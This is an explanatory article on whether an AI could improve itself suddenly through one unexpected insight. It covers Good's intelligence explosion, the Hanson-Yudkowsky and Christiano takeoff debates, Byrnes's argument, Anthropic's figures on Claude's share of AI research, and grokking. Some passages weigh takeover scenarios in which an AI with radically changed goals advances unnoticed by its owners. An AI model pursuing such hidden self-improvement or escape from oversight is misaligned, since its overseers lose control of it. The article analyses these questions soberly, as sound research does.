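# Sudden self-improvement through an unexpected insight: intelligence explosion arguments, living-neuron machines and how to judge them

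## The scenario and the ideas behind it

Sudden self-improvement through an unexpected insight is a hypothetical scenario in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system discovers an idea that its makers did not foresee, quickly becomes far more capable, and uses the new ability to improve itself again. In one version, the system is a hybrid of ordinary software and living brain tissue, connected by a chip whose electrodes stimulate the neurons and record their firing. The insight comes from combining the two.

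The general idea, usually called the intelligence explosion, is about sixty years old. It describes accelerating progress in which AI systems design more capable successors, which do the same in turn. This scenario adds living tissue and a single decisive insight, and these additions need their own arguments.

The scenario can be divided into three claims. The tissue claim is that living neurons add an ability the software lacked. The insight claim is that one new idea makes capability jump well above the earlier trend. The loop claim is that the improved system makes further improvements, which lead to more.

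Any of these three claims could be true while the other two are false. Neurons on a chip might learn a task from fewer attempts than software needs, a real added ability, without anyone or anything having an insight. An insight might come to a machine with no living cells, or to a human researcher, and make training AI much cheaper, but bring no further gains because the next idea is as hard to find as ever. A loop might run for years on thousands of small gains, none of them a jump. So evidence for one claim adds little support for the others. The whole scenario requires all three, so someone who gives each claim an even chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the scenario a one in eight chance.

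### Good's argument

The loop claim is the oldest. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument implicitly relies on repetition, with each machine designing a better designer than itself.

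The argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", though most of it is hard to fault. If a machine beats everyone at every intellectual task, and design is an intellectual task, then it beats everyone at design. A better designer may well produce a better machine, but the argument doesn't establish how much better. Suppose the first machine improves on human work by 10 points on some scale, its successor adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is then better than its maker, yet the total gain never reaches 20. An explosion requires the gains to stay large as the easy improvements run out. Whether they do depends on how research works, which logic alone cannot settle.

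John von Neumann, another founder of computing, considered a related problem in the late 1940s, when he was thinking about machines that build machines. He supposed that machines below a critical level of "complication" can only make things simpler than themselves, while above that level the process can become explosive. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) revive the idea for present-day AI in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They hypothesise that the threshold lies in a system's ability to form and use an adequate description of its own workings. They find no evidence that current models have that ability in full, and they observe that most attempts at autonomous self-improvement level off quickly. In one well-known method, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. The threshold remains a conjecture, since nobody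 has a way to measure the "complication" of a language model. If something like it exists, though, a single insight might move a system past it, so that its gains grow instead of shrinking.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it doesn't need an unexpected insight. The scenario starts with a less capable machine and relies on the insight to improve it. Good's argument bears on the claim about the loop, but not on the other two claims.

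Writers now call the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how much the term covers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that people often reserve it for a process that needs no human intervention. Ord uses it for any case of AI contributing to the making of better AI, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement is already well under way by Ord's definition, though it has not yet begun by the narrow one. The broad definition is better here because it leaves open whether an explosion will follow.

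### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" causes more confusion, because people use it for three quite different things.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Models of self-improvement often begin with the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the AI's ability or efficiency, k is a constant, and the growth exponent p expresses how strongly present ability feeds back into the speed of progress. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and A keeps doubling at regular intervals. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. With p = 2, for example, the solution is A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), where A₀ is the starting value, and A becomes infinite at t = 1/(kA₀). If kA₀ is 0.1 per year, A doubles in the first five years, again in the next two and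 a half, and again in the following fifteen months, and it becomes infinite at year ten.

Using the model does not require believing that growth will become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes this. The usual view is that some limit takes hold before the predicted date and the model stops fitting. Until then, it may still describe an enormous rise better than an exponential would.

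Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" a different sense in a 1993 essay. He argued that once minds greater than human ones exist, the models people use to predict the future will fail, much as an observer cannot see past the horizon of a black hole. His claim is about the limits of forecasting, so it could be true even if every measurable quantity stayed finite. Extremely fast progress would not be enough to make it true if that progress were predictable.

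People also use "the Singularity" loosely, to mean rapid change or whatever comes at the end of it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a long study from Google DeepMind, that the word commonly refers to the outcome of a fast takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it), even where the growth curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Company leaders use the word this way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, a news report from August 2026, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placing us in its "foothills". Altman's remark makes no sense on the mathematical meaning, since a date at which a curve becomes infinite is not something one can be in. A listener can infer from it that Altman thinks AI is moving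 very fast, but nothing about the value of p.

### How developers build an AI, and where an insight could enter

A current language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is a neural network, which is in effect a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with more or less random weights and train the network by having it predict the next fragment of text across a vast amount of writing. After each batch, a program measures the error, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have made the error smaller, and nudges the weight in that direction. The model's abilities build up from an immense number of these nudges rather than being written in by hand. In a later stage of training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or computer code, and the training strengthens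 whatever patterns of text led to correct answers. In a sceptical essay, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits this stage with a number of the recent gains in coding and mathematics.

The quality of the result depends heavily on compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run the model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending on hardware by about 2.5. Together these have raised the compute in the largest training runs roughly fourfold each year for a decade. Better network designs and training procedures also let developers reach the same performance with less compute. They estimate that this algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year, with some estimates as high as sixfold. Multiplying the three factors gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down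 to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They warn that all three factors are uncertain.

Those figures give a rough sense of how large an insight would have to be to stand out. An idea that suddenly cut the compute needed for training to a tenth would equal about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress at the threefold rate, or one year of all three trends combined. That would be a very large discovery by the field's standards, but it would only bring forward performance that the trend was going to reach anyway.

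Finding better algorithms takes experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the making of a model into engineering (writing the code, running the machines, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). It says that most research consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that "eureka" moments come years apart. Its examples of such moments are the Transformer, the network design that all current frontier models use, and the mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for any given piece of text. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute the gains in efficiency largely to many small changes that add up.

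An insight here means, roughly, one piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of other problems easier to solve. It could enter this process at several points, and how sudden its effect can be depends on where it enters. A human or artificial researcher might think of a better network design or training procedure. The benefit can be deep, but it comes only after experiments and then a new training run. Alternatively, the network might learn a general method during training, in which case the insight is in the weights from the start.

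Or a finished model might work something out while in use. This poses a problem for the scenario, because ordinary use does not change the weights. The new idea exists as text in one conversation, and the system loses access to it unless something preserves it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four layers that a system can change in itself: the instructions and text in front of the model, its stored notes and skills, its weights, and the surrounding software that directs its work. A system can rewrite its notes or instructions in moments, but these are the shallower layers, and Zhang and colleagues judge that self-modification has so far remained shallow. The fast routes have tended to yield modest gains, while a new network design takes time to put to use. A sudden and large improvement would need an exception to this pattern, such as a finished model with far more ability than its users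 had yet managed to draw out.

### How much AI research AI already does

The claim about a self-improvement loop now concerns machines that exist. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. That figure measures code output more than thinking, so a better guide to research is an experiment the company ran that spring on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and the best achievable results. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

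In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the headline result, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives more detail. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but Claude did not run with full autonomy in any of it. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude studied how staff carried them out and graded the degree of automation, so the figure depends on a model's assessment of its own part in the work.

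Outside checks exist, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic commissioned METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio puts more weight on a study from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents worked on research questions from papers not yet published, and the scientists who had written the papers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at recognising that an approach had failed and starting again.

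Anthropic reports much the same weakness in its own models, which as of June still had large gaps in the judgement needed to choose goals. At the end of November, AISI described a similar division of labour across the industry. AI agents write and run code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas, while people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. At present, an AI's insight about how to build better AI would normally reach the next model only after a person had decided to pursue it.

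## What an insight is and how it differs from other causes of sudden progress

The definition of insight given earlier comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He proposed it in 2008, during a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI could improve itself very fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. One of them, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), separates three causes of sudden progress. Any of them may produce a steep rise on a graph, but they differ in what is likely to happen next.

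### Cascades, cycles and insights

A cascade is a series of different advances, each of which opens the way to the next. Yudkowsky's main example is the human brain, which he thinks pulled ahead of the chimpanzee brain through a series of improvements. He guesses that the need to model other individuals led our ancestors to better models of themselves, which helped language develop, which in turn brought politics and made outwitting rivals more valuable. He doesn't insist on this order, only that the series began in our ancestors and never did in the chimpanzees'. In a later example, farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing, although farming and writing are otherwise unrelated.

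This could have happened without natural selection ever speeding up. A process working at a constant rate can make rapid progress if each step makes another large one easy. As Yudkowsky puts it, our ancestors "fell up the stairs". A burst of progress in AI is therefore poor evidence by itself that anyone has found a master idea, because a dozen ordinary improvements that each enabled the next would produce the same burst. He admits that it is very hard to predict which advances will cascade, and that human evolution is only one example.

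A cycle repeatedly feeds the output of a process back in as its input. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The outcome depends on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. As long as k is below 1, every chain eventually dies out, and a single fission leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions in all, counting itself. That is 10 fissions when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and about 1,667 when it is 0.9994. So as Fermi had the last control rod pulled out in stages, the radiation levelled off at a higher reading each time. Then he had the rod pulled out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the reading would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the radiation doubled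 every two minutes for the 28 minutes that he let the pile run. Those fourteen doublings were a 16,000-fold increase.

Neutron multiplication factors of 0.9994 and 1.0006 differ by about a tenth of one per cent. But if two piles with those factors each start with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 rounds one has two or three neutrons left and the other has about 400,000. The chain reaction was already so close to its threshold that any small increase would have carried it over, so there was nothing special about the last twelve inches of the rod. An AI takeoff might likewise begin with an unremarkable improvement if the self-improvement loop were already close to sustaining itself, and it would then be a mistake to credit a great idea.

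Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact. Fermi could calculate k in advance because neutrons are all alike, but improvements to software are all different. A programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, and nobody has a common unit for counting discoveries. At best, one could look at improvements in aggregate and ask how many more each one leads to on average. One reader of the post made a more damaging objection, which was that Fermi expected something to happen at the fifty-seventh layer because he had a powerful theory that made exact predictions, and Yudkowsky had no such theory of AI. The reactor is good evidence that smooth changes can have abrupt effects, but it does not show whether AI research has a threshold of this kind or how far away it is.

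In a cascade one solution leads to the next, whereas an insight "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems". Yudkowsky's standard example is calculus. A person who knows calculus can work out the path of a planet or the cooling of a cup of tea without making a separate discovery for each. Abstraction makes this possible, because the person understands why a solution works apart from the case in which it was first found. To illustrate the lack of abstraction, Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolved the ability to add 5 to things, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually they had so many special cases that general addition would have brought them no advantage, so they never evolved it. He does credit natural selection with a few near-equivalents of insight, such as the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. When the ribosome first evolved,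 it could make far more kinds of protein than the organism needed, which made a huge number of later adaptations easier to evolve.

The post's most important remark for this scenario is that insights have often cascaded in human history but "don't quite cycle". Calculus led to mathematical physics, which led to much else. But nobody could repeat what Newton did and get a second calculus twice as powerful, then a third three times as powerful. Each insight improves what people or machines can do only once. To keep improving, the system needs either further insights, all of them different, or a more repetitive source of progress. Yudkowsky expects one kind of insight to come closer to forming a cycle. He thinks an AI's growth will jump when it becomes able to do AI theory itself, because it can then look for the next idea on its own. This is a prediction about what an AI would do with that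 ability, and it doesn't follow from the definition of insight.

### How breadth decides the size of the jump

How much time an insight saves depends on how many problems it helps with. Suppose a research group faces a thousand problems that take 10 days each, or 10,000 days in total. An insight takes 500 days to find and cuts each problem to a single day. The total falls to 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 days, which is almost seven times faster. Now suppose the insight is just as hard to find and speeds up the problems it applies to just as much, but applies to only 200 of them. The group spends 500 days finding it, 200 days on those problems and 8,000 days on the rest. The total is 8,700 days, only 13% less than without the insight.

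| Problems the insight helps with | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 6.7 times |
| 900 | 2,400 | 4.2 times |
| 500 | 6,000 | 1.7 times |
| 200 | 8,700 | 1.15 times |

Most of the benefit disappears quickly as the insight's breadth falls. Even when it applies to 900 of the 1,000 problems, the remaining hundred take up 1,000 of the 2,400 days. Making the insight more powerful doesn't help much either. If it solved its 200 problems instantly and took no time to find, the group would still need 8,000 days for the others. Kaj Sotala, who wrote a summary of the debate for Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, makes the same point with Amdahl's law, a rule about adding processors to a computer. If a fraction f of the work becomes n times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. With f at 0.2, the whole can never become more than 1.25 times faster, however large n is.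 For example, an insight into the design of neural networks would not speed up the manufacture of chips.

The example also shows why an insight can take onlookers by surprise. A group that spends its first 500 days looking for the insight solves no problems, while a rival using the old method solves 50. The group then works at ten times the rival's pace and overtakes it around day 556. Anyone who judged the two by their results would have wrongly favoured the rival for a year and a half. The calculation assumes that the search succeeds, but real researchers don't know beforehand whether 500 days will be enough, or whether there is anything to find.

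### The feeling of insight

Psychologists use the word "insight" differently. In the tradition that began with the Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century, it means restructuring, in which a person who has been looking at a problem in an unhelpful way suddenly sees it in another way that leads to the solution. This often comes with an "aha" experience, a feeling that the answer arrived all at once and must be right. Researchers have commonly taken the feeling as a sign that restructuring took place, which implies that it should accompany only correct answers.

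A strong "aha" feeling doesn't guarantee that a solution is correct. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, showed 70 students short films of magic tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. The students proposed 1,778 solutions, of which 1,124 were wrong, and rated the strength of the "aha" for each on a scale from 0 to 100. Correct solutions averaged 66.5 and wrong ones 52.3, but 417 of the wrong solutions (37%) scored above the average for correct ones. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty went with a strong "aha" whether the solution was right or wrong.

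That 37% is a share of the wrong answers, so it doesn't give the chance that an answer with an "aha" is wrong. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, come closer to measuring that chance, using three kinds of word puzzle. Answers that people said had come by insight were correct 63%, 38% and 63% of the time, compared with 38%, 19% and 34% for answers they had worked out step by step. On these puzzles, a feeling of insight was therefore a better sign of a correct answer than methodical work was, but more than a third of the insight answers were still wrong on two kinds of puzzle, and most were wrong on the other.

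Experimenters can also produce the feeling on purpose. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) had 150 students read lists of related words, such as "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve anagrams. One of the anagrams looked like a related word, such as "gardener", but its letters spelled an unrelated one, such as "endanger". Students gave a wrong answer with an "aha" on 37% of trials with this anagram, compared with 7% to 9% for the others. These false insights felt almost as strong as the true ones, at 5.8 against 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

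The link between the feeling and restructuring is weaker still. In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) gave 377 students four puzzles about moving matchsticks or coins and asked for the first move that came to mind. The feeling was strongest in students whose first move was already right. If it marked restructuring, it should have been strongest in those who started with a wrong move and then found the answer. Wiley and Miller conclude that people infer an "aha" from cues such as the ease and pleasure of reaching a solution, though they can't rule out that some students had restructured the problem before reporting a move.

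None of this counts against insight in Yudkowsky's sense, because that kind of insight and the "aha" feeling can each occur without the other. Solving an anagram may bring an "aha" without making any other problem easier, while a change to a training procedure that excites nobody may reduce the work needed for hundreds of later experiments. For a claim about a machine, the useful evidence is that other problems have become easier to solve. A researcher's confidence or a language model's emphatic announcement of a breakthrough is weak evidence of that.

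### Whether AI is one idea short

Yudkowsky thinks a single idea could matter so much mainly because of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains have mostly the same areas, yet only humans build spacecraft. In his debate with Hanson, he says that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly doesn't connect the caller to someone who is 90% Eliezer Yudkowsky. Similarly, an AI with nearly all the right parts might be unimpressive until somebody added the last one.

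The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this possibility in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Recalcitrance might usually be high. But suppose programmers take a long time to find one key idea, while computers and everything else the system needs keep getting better. Those improvements have little visible effect until programmers find the idea. Then they all take effect together, and the system could go directly from below human level to far above it.

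Whether that could happen depends on how the parts of intelligence combine. Suppose, for illustration, that ability is the product of five components, each scored between 0 and 1. Four have reached 0.9 and the fifth is stuck at 0.01, so the product is 0.0066. Raising the fifth to 0.9 takes the product to 0.59, a ninetyfold increase. If ability were the average of the five scores instead, the same change would raise it from 0.72 to 0.90, a gain of about a quarter. Bostrom's case requires the components to combine roughly as a product, with one far behind the rest.

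Hanson thinks that ability consists of a very large number of parts and that no single part affects the others that much. His favourite example in the debate is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart grasped the key ideas decades early and planned to use his tools to build better tools, much as a self-improving AI would. Yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. In Hanson's view, this is because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He compares a mind to New York. A planner could design a city with a much better layout, but few people would move there, because most of New York's value comes from what it contains.

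Hanson has also considered a run of great ideas. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, but he thought that even this would not let one AI take over the world. He also saw no sign of such a run, since in his experience AI researchers kept rearranging a few old designs. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he relies on studies of innovation, which find that most of it consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) he puts the probability of a full takeover scenario well below 1%. That estimate covers much more than a sudden insight, because the scenario also requires the advance to be broad, the project to keep it secret for a long time, the AI's goals to change radically and its owners not to notice.

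Yudkowsky replied that the importance of content doesn't settle the matter, because there may be master tricks for acquiring content faster. He gave the scientific method as an example. He also suggested that a good design could build its own knowledge from raw data, roughly as a baby does. Hanson disagreed, saying that babies inherit a great deal of content and that people couldn't create an effective AI just by finding the right architecture and feeding it lots of data. At the time he had some sympathy for Cyc, a project whose staff were typing in common-sense knowledge by hand.

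Events have favoured Yudkowsky on this point. Language models got most of their content from a general learning procedure run over a vast amount of text, rather than from people typing it in. But Hanson was closer to the truth about how progress would feel from year to year. It took years of work and a great deal of money to get the benefit of that general procedure. The gains have come from large organisations with enormous computers, and developers attribute most of the improvement in efficiency to many small changes.

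Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different case against the sudden jump in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that even if important ideas remain to be found, crude versions come first. Before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year. The comparison with chimpanzees is limited because natural selection did not optimize them for usefulness. Engineers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly than it did in evolution.

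The discussion in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) opens with Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage reply to the essay. He accepts that every breakthrough has precursors, and says that an almost critical nuclear reactor existed about an hour before the first critical one. But he rejects the inference from similar technology to similar impact. An AI built on 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of one built on all 20. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, added rather little to earlier AI techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. He also knows of no earlier cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

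He adds that the world outside the machine also has thresholds. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months, so an AI could improve a great deal without affecting the economy until it became able to get round such obstacles. He also argues that the point about evolution supports the opposite conclusion. Selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting neighbours produced a brain that could also design a nuclear power plant, so some fairly small change to an ape's brain must open up many fields at once, whatever abilities natural selection favoured.

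These replies refute the claim that a slightly worse AI must have a slightly smaller effect. They give much less reason to think a jump is likely, and Christiano's argument needs only a strong tendency. The record of language models so far supports him, since crude versions came first and were useful enough that people paid for them. But gradual progress can still be fast, as the rapid rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research shows, and the record of one kind of AI is weak evidence about a kind that nobody has built yet. The question matters in practice because, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, a fast takeoff would come with little warning, and any safety methods would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error.

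### Byrnes's "simple(ish) core"

The fullest recent defence of the missing idea is *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, which he extended in July 2026. He argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units that he takes to be running more or less the same learning method. The instructions for building it fit into the genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to this design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what it does. So at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

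Byrnes guesses from this that a human-level AI of the new kind could be trained on something like a single gaming graphics card. Going from a system that seems irrelevant to one far beyond human ability might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. He expects such a short gap because a brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch. Reaching human understanding would be most of the work, and going past it would take little more, as it did for AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In his view, language models differ because they get their power from imitating human text, which gives them a quick start but then limits how far they can go.

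In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would drop so low that progress would be explosive even if the effort put into AI research stayed the same. This makes Byrnes's version unusual, because it depends almost entirely on the insight claim and doesn't need recursive self-improvement. He thinks that an AI able to do first-rate AI research would already have the general competence that matters, so a self-improvement loop would only shorten the last part of an already short period.

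Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook such a valuable idea for long, but he gives examples, including wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He said it might have an elegant proof that is hard to find, as many proofs that look elegant in hindsight were. Causal inference, which means working out causes from data, confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Byrnes relies most on the cortex itself, which he takes as proof that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered.

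Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* raised doubts more specific to AI. One pointed out that several rival network designs perform about as well as the Transformer and none does much better, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another answered that the rivals may all share a limitation of the general approach. A third, who had worked on models of deeper brain structures, thought that the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does. On that view, the missing ingredient lies elsewhere in the brain, and future AI will be a language model with something added. A fourth accepted for the sake of argument that intelligence has a simple core, but still doubted that the finished algorithms would come quickly.

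That last doubt seems right. The cortex proves that a better learning method is possible, but not that the method is a single idea or that half of it would be useless. The human genome holds about three billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes, which leaves room for one principle or for many thousands of separate tricks. Byrnes replies that a smooth takeoff needs a peculiar bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it below superhuman level through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one, but since nobody has built such an AI, that is weak evidence that no such bottleneck exists.

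Byrnes also underestimated language models. In 2025 he expected them to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines. Since then Claude agents have designed and run a series of experiments on their own and outdone two human researchers. Byrnes did consider that language models might discover the new method by themselves, and said that this would make little difference to the dangers he cares about. But the discovery could then come much sooner. He believes that progress will come from researchers testing ideas on very small models, which takes little compute and gives quick results, and AI agents can already do a great deal of that work.

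## Sudden improvement during the training of neural networks

Researchers can save copies of a neural network as it trains and inspect them later, so training runs are a good place to look for something like insight in a machine. Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later start to solve new ones. Some large language models can do things that smaller ones seem unable to do at all. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes stop, write that they have made a mistake and start again.

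### Grokking

A network that has memorised its training examples usually does badly on new ones, and training it for longer rarely helps much. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an extreme exception in *Grokking*, and the title is their name for it. They trained small Transformers, with about 400,000 weights, to fill in tables such as the one for division modulo 97. (In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers start again from 0 after 96, as hours on a clock do after 12.) Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it was still doing little better than guessing on the other half, but by about a million steps it got nearly all of that right too.

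That rise was less sudden than it looks on the usual graph, where each division of the time axis stands for ten times as many steps as the last. On an ordinary axis, it would spread over most of the run. The delay depends on the amount of data. When the network had barely enough examples, removing another 1% of them lengthened the delay by 40–50%. With plenty of examples, performance on old and new problems improved more or less together.

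Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network does during the delay. They trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. By examining its weights, they found that it had learned to add by rotating around a circle.

The network first turns each number a into an angle of ka/113 of a full turn, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It then uses rules from trigonometry to combine the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct. A single frequency doesn't clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. For example, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.99 at frequency 35. The network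 used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and the one off by 8 gets about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this with ablation, removing parts of the network to see whether its performance depended on them. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing everything else instead slightly improved its performance.

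Once the researchers understood the finished mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present in earlier copies of the network. During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised answers and made no use of the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the mechanism grew steadily while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. Over this period, removing the five frequencies harmed the network's answers on its training examples more and more, so it was relying less on memory. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

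Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step, causes the clearing away. A general rule needs smaller weights than thousands of memorised answers do, so it gradually replaces them. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. Power and colleagues did see grokking without weight decay, perhaps because they trained on random batches, whose noise can have a similar effect. More recent theory examines where the frequencies come from. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some of a network's random starting weights happen to suit the task and training builds on those.

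Grokking fits the definition of insight very well in one respect. A single rule replaced thousands of separate answers and solved about 8,900 pairs that the network had never seen. But the rule took 8,000 passes to form, and it is useful only for addition modulo 113. The sudden change was in the test score, which did not reflect the work that led up to it. A count of solved problems would likewise not reflect the work of a research group that spent 500 days on an insight before solving any.

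Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Researchers still usually cannot, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models. Nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede a new ability started from the finished model and worked backwards. The survey also states that nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking apply to the training of large language models, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data.

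Language models do have something comparable, called an induction head. This small mechanism finds an earlier occurrence of the current words and predicts that whatever followed them then will follow again. The survey describes experiments from 2022 in which induction heads formed during a short part of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion fragments of text. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, though their overall error showed only a small bump. When the experimenters changed the models' design to make induction heads easier to form, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models improved earlier. This is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement.

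Induction heads are a better example of insight than modular addition, because all kinds of text contain repetition and so one mechanism improves many predictions. But the change may be gradual when examined in detail. In later controlled experiments, many individual parts of the network developed the behaviour slowly, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement.

The small bump also shows how a smooth overall curve can hide abrupt changes. If a model learned each of a thousand skills suddenly but at a different time, and each skill contributed a thousandth of the model's score, the total would appear to rise steadily.

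### Abilities that appear with scale

Until about 2022, many of the surprises in AI came from making models bigger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, until they reached 13 billion weights.

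A failure that seems to call for a new idea can turn out to need only a larger model. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected a flaw in the basic design and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without a major change of design.

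These jumps are between separate models, so they don't show any one system suddenly improving. The graphs also compress the horizontal axis, as they do for grokking. The PaLM model that succeeded used about ten times the compute of the next smaller version. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about twenty months.

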